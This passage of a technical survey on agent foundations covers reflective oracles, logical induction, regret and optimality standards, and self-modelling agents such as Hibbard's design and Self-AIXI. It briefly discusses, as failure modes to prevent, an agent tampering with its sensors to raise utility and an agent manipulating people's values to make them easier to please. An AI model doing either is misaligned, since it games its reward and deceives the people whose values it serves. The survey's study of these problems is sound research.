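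Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for games. Several such agents playing together play a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only its own. For every Nash equilibrium, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. In games with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

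### The grain-of-truth problem

Agents that learn from experience face another difficulty, because they don't know one another's policies and have to consider many possibilities. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game can learn to predict one another and come close to a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives some probability to what the others actually do. This condition is called a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

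An agent's best response is usually harder to compute than the policies it responds to. AIXI, for example, considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains another AIXI.

A small class of policies can avoid this. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in any round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. One such class contains the policies that cooperate until a chosen time or until another player defects, and then always defect. Once someone has defected, everyone will keep defecting, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to choose when to start defecting. The best response is therefore in the same class, but the class suits only one known game. The class of all policies would contain every best response, but it is too large for any prior to give every policy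 a positive probability.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, was the first to solve the problem for a rich class. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike states that Bayesian agents, which update a prior as they learn, have a grain of truth even if their environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor find that the 2016 work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide a full solution.

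The class consists of all policies that a program can carry out using random choices and one fixed reflective oracle. Some programs never finish and so do not specify a complete policy, but the oracle's answers fill in the missing probabilities. Every program then represents a policy in the class, so an agent can form a prior by listing all programs and giving each a positive weight.

The program that combines these policies must itself belong to the class, and its calculation requires its own probabilities. It can get its own code by Kleene's theorem, but simulating itself would start an endless chain of self-simulations, so it queries the oracle instead. It first checks whether the probability it needs is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range of 1/1,024. The agent can then estimate the value of each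 action and use the oracle to determine which is better. If two actions have exactly the same value, the oracle may choose between them at random. The best response is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class and has a positive weight in the prior.

Earlier impossibility results do not apply to this class. John Nachbar's results assume, roughly, that for every policy with random choices, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only picks actions that the first gives a reasonable probability. The new class violates this assumption because it contains a policy that, at step $t$, asks the oracle what the $t$-th program on the list would do and does the opposite. Each deterministic program therefore disagrees with this policy at some step. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's result relies on small random changes to the rewards, so that two actions almost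 never have exactly the same value. Players then have no reason to randomise, and predictable players can be exploited. The new class does not allow arbitrary changes of this kind, and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs so that the values become exactly equal.

Some reflective oracles are also computable in the limit. A program can produce a series of growing tables that converge to such an oracle, where the $k$-th table answers the first $k$ questions with probabilities in steps of $2^{-k}$. So there are limit-computable policies that learn to respond almost optimally to one another in any computable game, even if the players do not know the game or that other players exist. For any positive margin, the probability that each player's policy is within that margin of its best response approaches 1.

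The construction also fills a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI. The original proofs assumed that the agent's policy is among the policies it considers, but gave no class of policies for which this is true. With a shared reflective oracle, such a class exists.

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor doubt that separate players can be expected to share one oracle. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent, which can use the same oracle to model itself and its environment. The environment doesn't have to use an oracle, as long as the environment belongs to the class of environments the agent considers.

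### What a logical inductor learns about itself

A reasoner without an oracle needs a way to hold beliefs about calculations it has not finished, including its own. Taylor told Dewey in March 2016 that no theory of this kind existed, but published one with four other researchers that September. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities day by day.

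"Logical Induction" treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.7 is a price of 70 cents, at which anyone may buy or sell. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

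To set its prices, the program combines more and more trading strategies into a single trader. On day $n$, it searches for prices at which that trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, so the trader's total gain never exceeds one dollar. The trader's orders depend on the day's prices, and the prices depend on the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this further circular dependency by requiring that orders change continuously with prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist.

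Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns what its own probabilities are. Suppose that each day it considers a new statement, and also the claim that its probability for that statement is between 0.6 and 0.8. As the days pass, its confidence in the claim approaches certainty when the probability is 0.7 and zero when the probability is 0.3. It may remain unsure only when the probability is within a small margin of 0.6 or 0.8, and that margin shrinks over time. The result holds for any series of statements that a program can write out efficiently, but it does not guarantee a correct belief about any one statement on a given day.

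The reasoner can also handle statements about the probability it assigns them. Suppose the statement for day $n$ is "on day $n$, the reasoner gives this statement a probability below 0.8". If the probability is below 0.8, the statement is true and a share in it is worth $1, so traders buy and the price rises. If the probability is 0.8 or more, the statement is false and traders sell. The probabilities converge to 0.8, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 each will fall on. If traders could switch suddenly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would be stable, just as no yes-or-no answer is consistent for the program that contradicts the oracle.

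A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Its current expectation of a quantity approaches its current expectation of its later estimate, so in the long run it does not predict that its mind will change in a particular direction. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 0.95, its probability for the statement under that assumption is at least 0.95. The theorem allows for statements about the inductor's own later beliefs. If a statement is true only when its later probability is below 0.5, the inductor gives almost no probability to the statement being true and its later probability being 0.5 or more.

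Even well-calibrated beliefs of this kind can lead to poor choices. Suppose an agent faces the original Offer every day and uses a logical inductor to predict whether it will take the sure option. It takes the sure option if the predicted probability of doing so is below 1/2, and the risky one otherwise. The statement "the agent takes the sure option today" is then true exactly when the inductor assigns it a probability below 1/2, so the probabilities converge to 1/2. The share of days on which the agent takes the sure option keeps returning to about half. On the other days it takes the risky option and earns nothing, because its program did not pick the sure option. At those times its average income is about 1/4, half of what it would earn by always taking the sure option. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this loss because they judge options by the rewards they actually receive.

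### What a bounded agent could use

Reflective oracles avoid paradox by allowing random answers, and logical induction does so in a similar way, by ruling out sudden changes in trading. Unlike logical induction, a reflective oracle gives consistent answers about every program from the start, but no agent can build one. If an agent used a computable approximation instead, it would not know how long to wait for the answers to settle, as with the limit-computable version of AIXI.

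A logical inductor is an ordinary program that could in principle run on a real computer. But its guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate in general how long to wait. Such a program would give, for each statement, a day by which that statement must have a probability above 0.99 if it is provable, and a day for every higher threshold. The probability of an unprovable statement always settles below 1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. Checking the deadlines while searching for a proof would then show whether any statement is provable, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues also call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal", and their algorithm cannot concentrate computation on the questions that matter for a decision.

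A bounded agent could still borrow the idea of responding gradually to a prediction about itself. In the Offer with a separate run, suppose that an agent predicts it will take the risky option with probability 0.9. If it always took whichever option looked better, its predictions would then alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Suppose instead that it sets its probability to 1/2 plus half of the risky option's payoff minus the sure one's. The risky option would pay 0.1, which is 0.4 less than the sure one, so the next probability is 0.3. The probabilities after that are 0.6, 0.45, 0.525 and 0.4875, and they approach the consistent value of 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that continuity is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid such paradoxes.

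Neither theory solves the five-and-ten problem for an agent that must work out the consequences of its actions by itself. Fallenstein and colleagues give their agents a program that supplies those consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how a reasoner should answer questions about things it knows to be logically impossible. An agent that can prove it will take the $5 faces such a question when it considers what would happen if it took the $10.

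## Theoretical standards for an agent's performance

An agent needs a standard to measure how much better it could have performed, because even a consistent forecast of its performance does not show this. Standards differ in what the ideal agent can know and compute. The definitions below treat the agent as dualistic because it is unclear whether an embedded agent has a well-defined optimum.

### The best policy for the true environment

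The most demanding standard is the policy of an agent that knows exactly how its environment $\mu$ works and can compute without limit, at no cost in time or energy:

$$\pi_\mu^* = \arg\max_\pi V_\mu^\pi$$

This ideal knows the probability of every chance event but not its outcome. An agent's regret at a given point is $V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$, the ideal's value from that point on minus the agent's own.

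Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options that randomly pay 1 or 0, the first averaging 0.6 and the second 0.5. An ideal agent always takes the first. An agent that takes it 80% of the time earns 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58 on average, so its regret, the shortfall from the ideal agent's average, is 0.02 per step, or 200 over 10,000 steps.

The agent cannot calculate its regret from its average reward alone. Its average would also be 0.58 if the better option gave an average reward of 0.58 and the agent always chose it, but its regret would then be zero. The agent therefore has to estimate the average reward of each option, including the one it seldom chooses.

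Confidence bounds show how far such estimates may be off. By an inequality named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, the average of $n$ independent payments between 0 and 1 lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. After 10,000 steps, the agent has tried the first option 8,000 times and the second 2,000 times. Suppose the observed averages are exactly 0.6 and 0.5. With $\delta = 0.025$ for each, the agent can be 95% confident that the first option pays between 0.583 and 0.617 and the second between 0.467 and 0.533. The options therefore differ by at most 0.15. The agent took the worse one in a fifth of the steps, so its regret was at most 0.03 per step.

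After only 100 steps with the same averages, the ranges overlap and the agent cannot tell which option is better. If the second option is better, the agent chose wrongly 80% of the time, and the ceiling on its regret is 0.32. These figures assume that the payoffs never change and that the agent makes the calculation once, at a step fixed in advance.

An agent that has only taken the second option is worse off. The first option could yield any reward up to 1, so the ceiling stays near 0.5 no matter how long the agent's record gets.

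### The Bayes-optimal policy

A less demanding standard keeps the unlimited computing power but takes away the knowledge of the environment. The ideal has only a prior, which gives each possible environment $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$. It acts optimally for the weighted mixture of them all:

$$\pi_\xi^* = \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi, \qquad \xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$$

AIXI is an ideal of this kind.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives an example in which this ideal and the previous one lead to different actions. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and one who answers "No" loses it. After a dozen rounds, "Yes" is the sensible answer, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth. The best policy for the true environment is to answer "No" in that round, but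 a Bayes-optimal player with any ordinary prior answers "Yes".

A Bayes-optimal agent can also have regret that never shrinks. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives either 0.6 every time or nothing every time. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and assigns a probability of 0.25 to the second option giving 0.6. Trying that option once and then keeping the better of the two has an expected discounted average reward of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.4875. This is less than 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the second option. If that option does give 0.6, the agent gets 0.1 less than it could have at every step.

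How serious this can get depends on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) takes any computable policy $\pi$ and constructs an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives no reward after the first departure. Its "dogmatic" prior gives this environment a weight of $1/2$ and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. Both predict the same percepts while the agent follows $\pi$, so no evidence it sees can change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains about 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ would end all reward. The expected value of departing is then less than 0.01, so the agent keeps following $\pi$ as long as the ordinary mixture predicts a higher value for doing so.

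An AIXI agent with a bad prior could take the worse of two options forever. For example, in a task that rewards correct guesses of the next bit, it could follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half. AIXI's definition allows such a prior because the prior still gives every computable environment some weight.

The prior depends on the choice of universal computer. One suggestion for ruling out unnatural choices is to require that the computer and some reference computer can each run the other's programs with few extra bits, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody then has to choose the reference computer. The choice matters less for pure prediction, where changing the computer adds only a limited number of errors, because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

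AIXI's forecast of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, which is the most telling result of this work for self-modelling. Even then, AIXI can remain wrong about how much reward it could get with a different policy.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Hibbard notes that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would do better here, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so an agent cannot use Pareto optimality to measure its own efficiency. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the policy does where the two first differ, and no reward if it acts as the rival does.

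### Asymptotic optimality

Another way to avoid reliance on the prior is to compare the agent with the best policy for the true environment, but only in the long run, so that the cost of learning does not count. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong version and a weak one. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of a given class,

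$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

An agent that meets only the weak version may make serious mistakes for ever, provided that they become rare enough.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy meets the strong version in every computable environment. Their proof compares two environments. In the first, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking "down" three times in a row lowers the agent's value by about 0.14. A policy that becomes optimal must therefore stop taking "down" three times in a row after some step $T$.

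The second environment is the same until $T$. After that, the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The policy never chooses down three times in a row after $T$, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and acts the same in both. In the second it gets at most 0.5 a step, while choosing down every time is worth 0.81. For other discount factors the numbers change, but the gap is always at least 1/4.

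Kim and Lee cite a stronger form of the theorem, in which no deterministic policy can come within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the long run in every environment if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. The original proof reaches 1/4 by assuming that the policy has no lasting gap from the optimum in the first environment. If the policy may also fall short by $\varepsilon$ there, the same steps work only for $\varepsilon$ below 1/8.

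The argument does not apply to an agent that explores at random. Suppose that at step $t$ the agent chooses down with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The loss from exploring then shrinks toward zero. But the chance of three downs in a row is about $1/t$, and these chances sum to infinity, so the agent will almost surely make such a run infinitely often and eventually find the hidden reward.

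Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that an exploring agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if it looks only a limited distance ahead. The more their agent expects to learn about which environment it is in, the more likely it is to explore. Kim and Lee's AIQI, which explores at a fixed rate, can come within any chosen margin of the optimum if it has a grain of truth.

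AIXI does not meet even the weak version. Hutter had conjectured that it would, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Any deterministic agent that a computer can run also fails, because some environment runs a copy of the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program chooses. The agent receives no reward in that environment, so its regret is 1 at every step.

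Another weakness of the standard is that it measures regret from the agent's current situation. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that an agent in a trap can still count as optimal, because the best policy from inside the trap would do just as badly. If the solar controller sold its panel and could never get it back, its regret would be zero from then on. Exploration makes such accidents more likely. Leike and Hutter describe a weakly optimal agent, BayesExp, that has to take exploratory actions even when it knows they are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous.

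### The Legg–Hutter measure

Instead of asking how an agent does in the one environment it inhabits, *Universal Intelligence* grades it across all of them:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ contains every computable environment whose rewards add up to at most 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score. The ideal has the same information and computing power as under the Bayesian standard.

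The measure favors agents that do well in many environments. *Universal Intelligence* ranks IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue excels in one fairly complicated environment, which carries little weight, and fails to exploit even obvious patterns elsewhere.

Because the weights come from a universal computer, the score is as arbitrary as AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter put a weight of 0.999 on an environment where the first action decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 forever or no reward at all. Every policy then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. If AIXI, under its usual prior, would take the action that leads to no reward, it scores near the bottom. With another choice of weights, a policy of doing nothing scores near the top. Hutter had conceded in 2009 that AIXI still lacked a convincing notion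 of optimality, and these results ruled out several candidates.

### Bounded optimality

All of these ideals think for free. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that no real program can do the same. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the best move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock. They propose to look for the best program instead of the best actions. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the finite set of programs it can run and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with known probabilities. A bounded-optimal program is

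$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average utility that program $l$ obtains when it runs on $M$, delays included. The ideal has the same hardware as the agent. Its only advantage is that somebody has already found the right program for it. Such a program always exists, because a finite set of programs has a best member. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and one or more of them would have the best expected results in tournament chess.

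Russell and Subramanian calculate the optimum for small cases. In one, an agent has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent then takes the best action it has found. Running the slowest rule alone yields 0.7 only if the deadline comes in the last three seconds, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the fastest rule and then the middle one has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence does better. An agent that runs only the slowest rule therefore scores 0.49 below an ideal agent that could run it instantly, but reprogramming could gain it at most 0.04, because 0.25 is the best its machine can do.

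One simulated machine reads the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

An agent's designer may have to learn the rules and their quality from experience. Suppose that each learned rule is within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule with the same running time, and that each estimate of a rule's quality is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth. Russell and Subramanian prove that a program built from these rules then satisfies

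$$V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \le \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$$

The quality estimates come from confidence bounds like those in the two-option example. The designer may underrate a good sequence by up to $\varepsilon_q$ and overrate the sequence that looks best by up to $\varepsilon_q$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_q = 0.02$, the program is therefore at most 0.05 short of the optimum. If the optimal sequence has three rules and each bound fails with probability 1%, this result holds with probability at least 94%. The learning happens outside the agent. If the agent did its own learning, it would use time and memory on the same machine, and the best program might keep changing.

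### The asymptotic version and Blum's speed-up theorem

Finding the exact optimum is rarely practical, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. Let $V_{\min}(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ obtains in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

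$$V_{\min}(l, kM, n) \ge V_{\min}(l', M, n)$$

Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ running $k$ times faster. A program meets this standard if speeding up its machine by a fixed factor would let it match any rival in all sufficiently complex environments.

The slack makes it possible to build programs for deadlines that nobody knows in advance. An agent can run good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, in order. By the time the 8-second program finishes, the machine has spent 15 seconds. In the worst case, the deadline comes just before that program finishes, and the agent has only the 4-second program's result. A machine four times as fast makes up for the time spent on the earlier programs and on the unfinished one.

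Even this standard can be impossible to meet. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another solves it faster on all but finitely many inputs. The difference can be enormous. Where the first program takes $2^{100}$ steps, the second might take 100. A third program is faster than the second in the same way, and the sequence never ends.

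Russell and Subramanian prove that, for ordinary problems with one input and one correct answer, a program is asymptotically bounded optimal exactly when no rival is faster by more than a constant factor on large inputs. On Blum's problems every program has such a rival, so none is asymptotically bounded optimal, whatever $k$ is. The exact standard still applies, because a machine with a fixed memory can run only finitely many programs. Blum's problems are artificial, and Schmidhuber compares them with the "pathological" environments in which a Gödel machine could never prove that a rewrite was useful, but they show that some problems have no fastest program to measure others against.

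### Efficiency relative to an observer

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines an agent's efficiency relative to an observer rather than an ideal agent. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient within some domain if it makes no error that the observer can systematically predict. For beliefs, this means the observer cannot foresee which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. An efficient agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but the observer should not be able to say beforehand that it will guess 10% too high. For choices, it means the agent does at least as well, by its own preferences, as it would with the best strategy the observer can think of.

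Prices of heavily traded shares are roughly efficient in the first sense relative to almost everyone. A modern chess program is efficient in the second sense relative to an ordinary player. If one of its moves looks strange to the player, the player has probably missed something. A stronger program could still beat it, so an agent can be efficient relative to a weak observer and still have large regret.

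A comment on the Arbital page argues that people could not predict a superintelligence's errors, because it would not keep a bias it knew about and would be better than people at predicting its remaining errors. The first reason also implies that testing whether an agent can predict its own errors reveals almost nothing about its performance, since the agent can correct any error it predicts. For example, an agent that notices that it overestimates its rewards can lower its forecasts. But an agent may also predict no errors because it doesn't know it is wrong. If it always takes an option that gives 0.5 because it believes the other gives 0.4, when the other actually gives 0.6, it is efficient relative to itself but loses 0.1 per step.

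The test is just as easy to pass for choices, because an agent passes whenever it knows of no better strategy. A chess program may know from its record that it misses one winning move in fifty, but it still passes if it cannot tell which ones it misses.

The test becomes informative when the observer has something the agent lacked when it chose, such as more time. An agent could store 100 decisions and later search each of them again for ten times as long. If the longer search correctly finds better choices for 12 of them, each worth two units more, the original decisions fell short by at least 0.24 units on average. This is a lower bound on the agent's average regret, whereas confidence bounds give an upper bound. The bounded inductive criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues similarly compares an agent with rival methods that the agent can test.

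### What an agent can find out about its own gap

An agent can compute its exact distance from a standard only in small, well-understood cases. Given $n$ decision rules, a known deadline distribution and a total running time of $L$, Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best sequence in a number of steps proportional to $n^2L$. This computation has to happen before the agent starts work, and the quality of the result depends on how accurate the figures for the rules and the deadline are.

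More often, the agent can only bound its distance from the standard. To do this for the two options, it needs enough trials of each and payoffs that do not change. Even the Legg–Hutter score has computable bounds once the universal computer is fixed, although nobody can compute $K$ exactly. Any program that describes an environment gives an upper limit on $K$, and therefore a lower limit on that environment's weight. If the tested environments have a total weight of at least 0.2 and the agent obtains a value of 0.9 in each, its score is at least 0.18. It is at most 0.98, because the total weight of all environments cannot exceed 1. Narrowing this range requires testing in many more environments, and the bounds do not show whether the chosen computer was a sensible one.

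An agent can approach asymptotic optimality without knowing how close it is. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent whose regret goes to zero in every computable environment, but that agent can never conclude that its regret is below 0.1. After any finite history, some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen and would give it a reward of 1 forever if it now took a different action from the one it is about to take. An agent that earns a reward of 0.58 therefore cannot rule out a regret of about 0.42, even after a million steps. To bound its regret more tightly, it has to assume something about its environment, such as stable rewards, or trust a prior that its experience may never test.

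## Learning to predict one's own value and policy

An agent that cannot measure how far it is from the best policy can still learn to predict how well it will do, and choose the action with the best predicted result. It can learn to predict this from a record of its past results, or it can predict its own later actions and work out what they will lead to.

### A self-model learned from past results

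The solar controller can trade 60 units of energy for a faster processor. Its current processor is too slow to determine what the new one is worth by working out the plans the controller would make with it. If the new processor is ten times as fast and would search for a minute before each movement of the panel, the current one would need ten minutes to reproduce each search, and the sun would move in that time.

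A patient agent would also have trouble valuing a faster processor. The usual calculation of value evaluates all possible futures with the agent's present model of the environment. It therefore leaves out much of the processor's benefit, which is that the agent will have a better model later.

Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, defines an agent that looks back instead. At each step it does the following:

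1. It goes back to each past action and calculates a value for it from the utilities that followed.
2. It adds these values to its history, as if they were observations.
3. It looks for a program that accounts well for the extended history, giving more weight to short programs. This program is a single model of the agent and its environment.
4. It uses the program to predict the value it would record for each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected value.

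Write $u_j$ for the utility at step $j$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. At step $t$, the recorded value of the action taken at step $i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u_j}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

rounded to one of a finite set of numbers. With a discount factor of 0.5 and utilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the first action gets

$$\frac{0.4+0.5\times 0.6+0.25\times 0.8}{1-0.125}=\frac{0.9}{0.875}\approx 1.03$$

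The divisor scales the sum up to what an endless series of utilities with the same average would give. The value can exceed 1 because a utility of 1 at every step would add up to 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first action's value is about 0.51.

Values for recent actions are less reliable. The third action's value, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, depends on a single utility. If the next utility is 0, that value drops to about 1.07, while the first action's value drops only from 1.03 to 0.96.

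In an email exchange with Hibbard (2015), Benja Fallenstein described what such a model could learn. If an agent's average score has risen each time it moved to better hardware, a model far too small to simulate the world, or the agent inside it, could still learn this pattern and predict a higher score after the next upgrade. Hibbard's analogy is a chess programmer who sees ratings of 2,000, 2,100 and 2,200 at search depths of six, seven and eight (invented figures). The programmer can expect a rating of about 2,300 at depth nine without knowing any of the moves the deeper search would choose.

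To make such a prediction, the agent needs some experience of upgrades. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard proposes a training stage in which designers force the agent to improve itself in various ways, so that it can learn how each improvement affects its value. They also force it to experience damage and to protect itself. After this stage, the agent chooses its own actions.

### When the values depend on the model

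Hibbard wants the agent's utility to depend on its model of the environment, not directly on its observations. An agent that values observations could get high utility by tampering with its sensors. The designers also think in terms of things in the world, such as energy reaching the grid, and the agent has to find these things in a model it learned by itself.

This makes the definition circular, because the recorded values depend on the utilities, the utilities depend on the model, and the model has to account for the recorded values. Hibbard avoids this by calculating the utilities with a model from an earlier step. On day ten, for example, the controller could calculate the utilities with its day-nine model, calculate the recorded values from them, and then fit its day-ten model to those values. The utilities therefore lag behind what the controller has learned. If it discovers on day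 ten that its energy meter is faulty, the day-ten utilities still rely on the meter.

The version in Hibbard's book uses separate models for the environment and for the agent's values, because it lets the agent act at random. In matching pennies, an opponent with more computing power can learn to predict any fixed rule the agent follows. Hibbard gives the agent an extra option, "choose at random", and has it learn the value of this option regardless of which action came up. If the opponent predicts every deliberate choice, choosing heads or tails earns nothing, while the random option earns half the prizes, so the agent learns to use it. But the environment responds only to the action that came up, not to how the agent chose it, so one model cannot represent both the environment and the agent's values.

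Hibbard also simulated this contest. Two agents used lookup tables to predict each other, and each agent's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one agent eventually got all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable.

The book bases utility on human values, so an agent could also cheat by making people easier to please. To prevent this, the agent evaluates the same events twice, using the values people held before its action and those they held afterwards. Under the strictest version of the rule, if the events score 0.9 by the earlier values and 1.2 by the later ones, the agent records a value of zero for the action.

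Hibbard does not prove that this agent approaches any optimum. He notes that a true model of the agent and its surroundings would have far more states than there are Planck times (about $10^{-43}$ seconds each) in a trillion years, so convergence to that model would be too slow to matter.

The recorded values also mix the quality of an action with the quality of the choices that followed it. If the controller bought a faster processor and then used it badly, the purchase would look like a mistake in the record. An agent can separate the two by explicitly predicting its own later choices.

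### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching through possible futures, and it repeats the search after each new percept. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero learn from earlier searches. They train a neural network to predict the moves their search selects, so later searches start from better guesses. Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to study an extreme case, in which prediction replaces search entirely.

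Self-AIXI uses two mixtures. The environment mixture $\xi$ predicts percepts, as in AIXI. The policy mixture $\zeta$ predicts the agent's own actions:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$$

Here $\omega$ is the weight of each policy. The agent takes the action that would be best if $\zeta$ made all its later choices:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t},a)$$

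AIXI's rule is the same except that it assumes optimal choices from then on.

Suppose $\zeta$ predicts that the agent will go left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and that going left is worth 0.6 and going right 0.9. The predicted self is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. The agent goes right, which is worth 0.21 more than the predicted self. Its history now contains this choice, so policies that favour going right gain weight. If $\zeta$ gives going right a probability of 0.6 the next time, the predicted self is worth 0.78.

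The change also affects earlier decisions. Suppose that, one step before choosing between left and right, the agent can take a different route worth 0.75. Ignoring discounting, it prefers that route while it expects 0.69 from the later choice, but not once it expects 0.78. In this way, one-step improvements can add up to a good long-term plan.

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. In every environment in the class, the expected gap between AIXI's value $V_\xi^*$ and Self-AIXI's value $V_\xi^{\pi_S}$, both computed under $\xi$, goes to zero. Under a further condition on how well $\xi$ would predict what happens under AIXI's policy, the two agents' values in the true environment also converge. The theorem compares Self-AIXI with AIXI, which can itself fall far short of the best policy for the true environment.

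The theorem assumes that the environment class contains the true environment and that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. It also requires what Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that the agent's prospects would not be much worse after actions it does not take.

To see what this condition does, let $\Delta$ be the gap between the optimal value and the value of the predicted self, both under $\xi$. As $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent, the advantage of the best next action over the predicted self shrinks on average below any number $\beta$. This limits the gain from changing one action, but changing several actions together could still gain much more. The condition rules this out. It requires the average gap after the worst next action to be at most $1+\alpha$ times the average gap after the action the agent takes, with $1+\alpha$ below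 $1/\gamma$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] < \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

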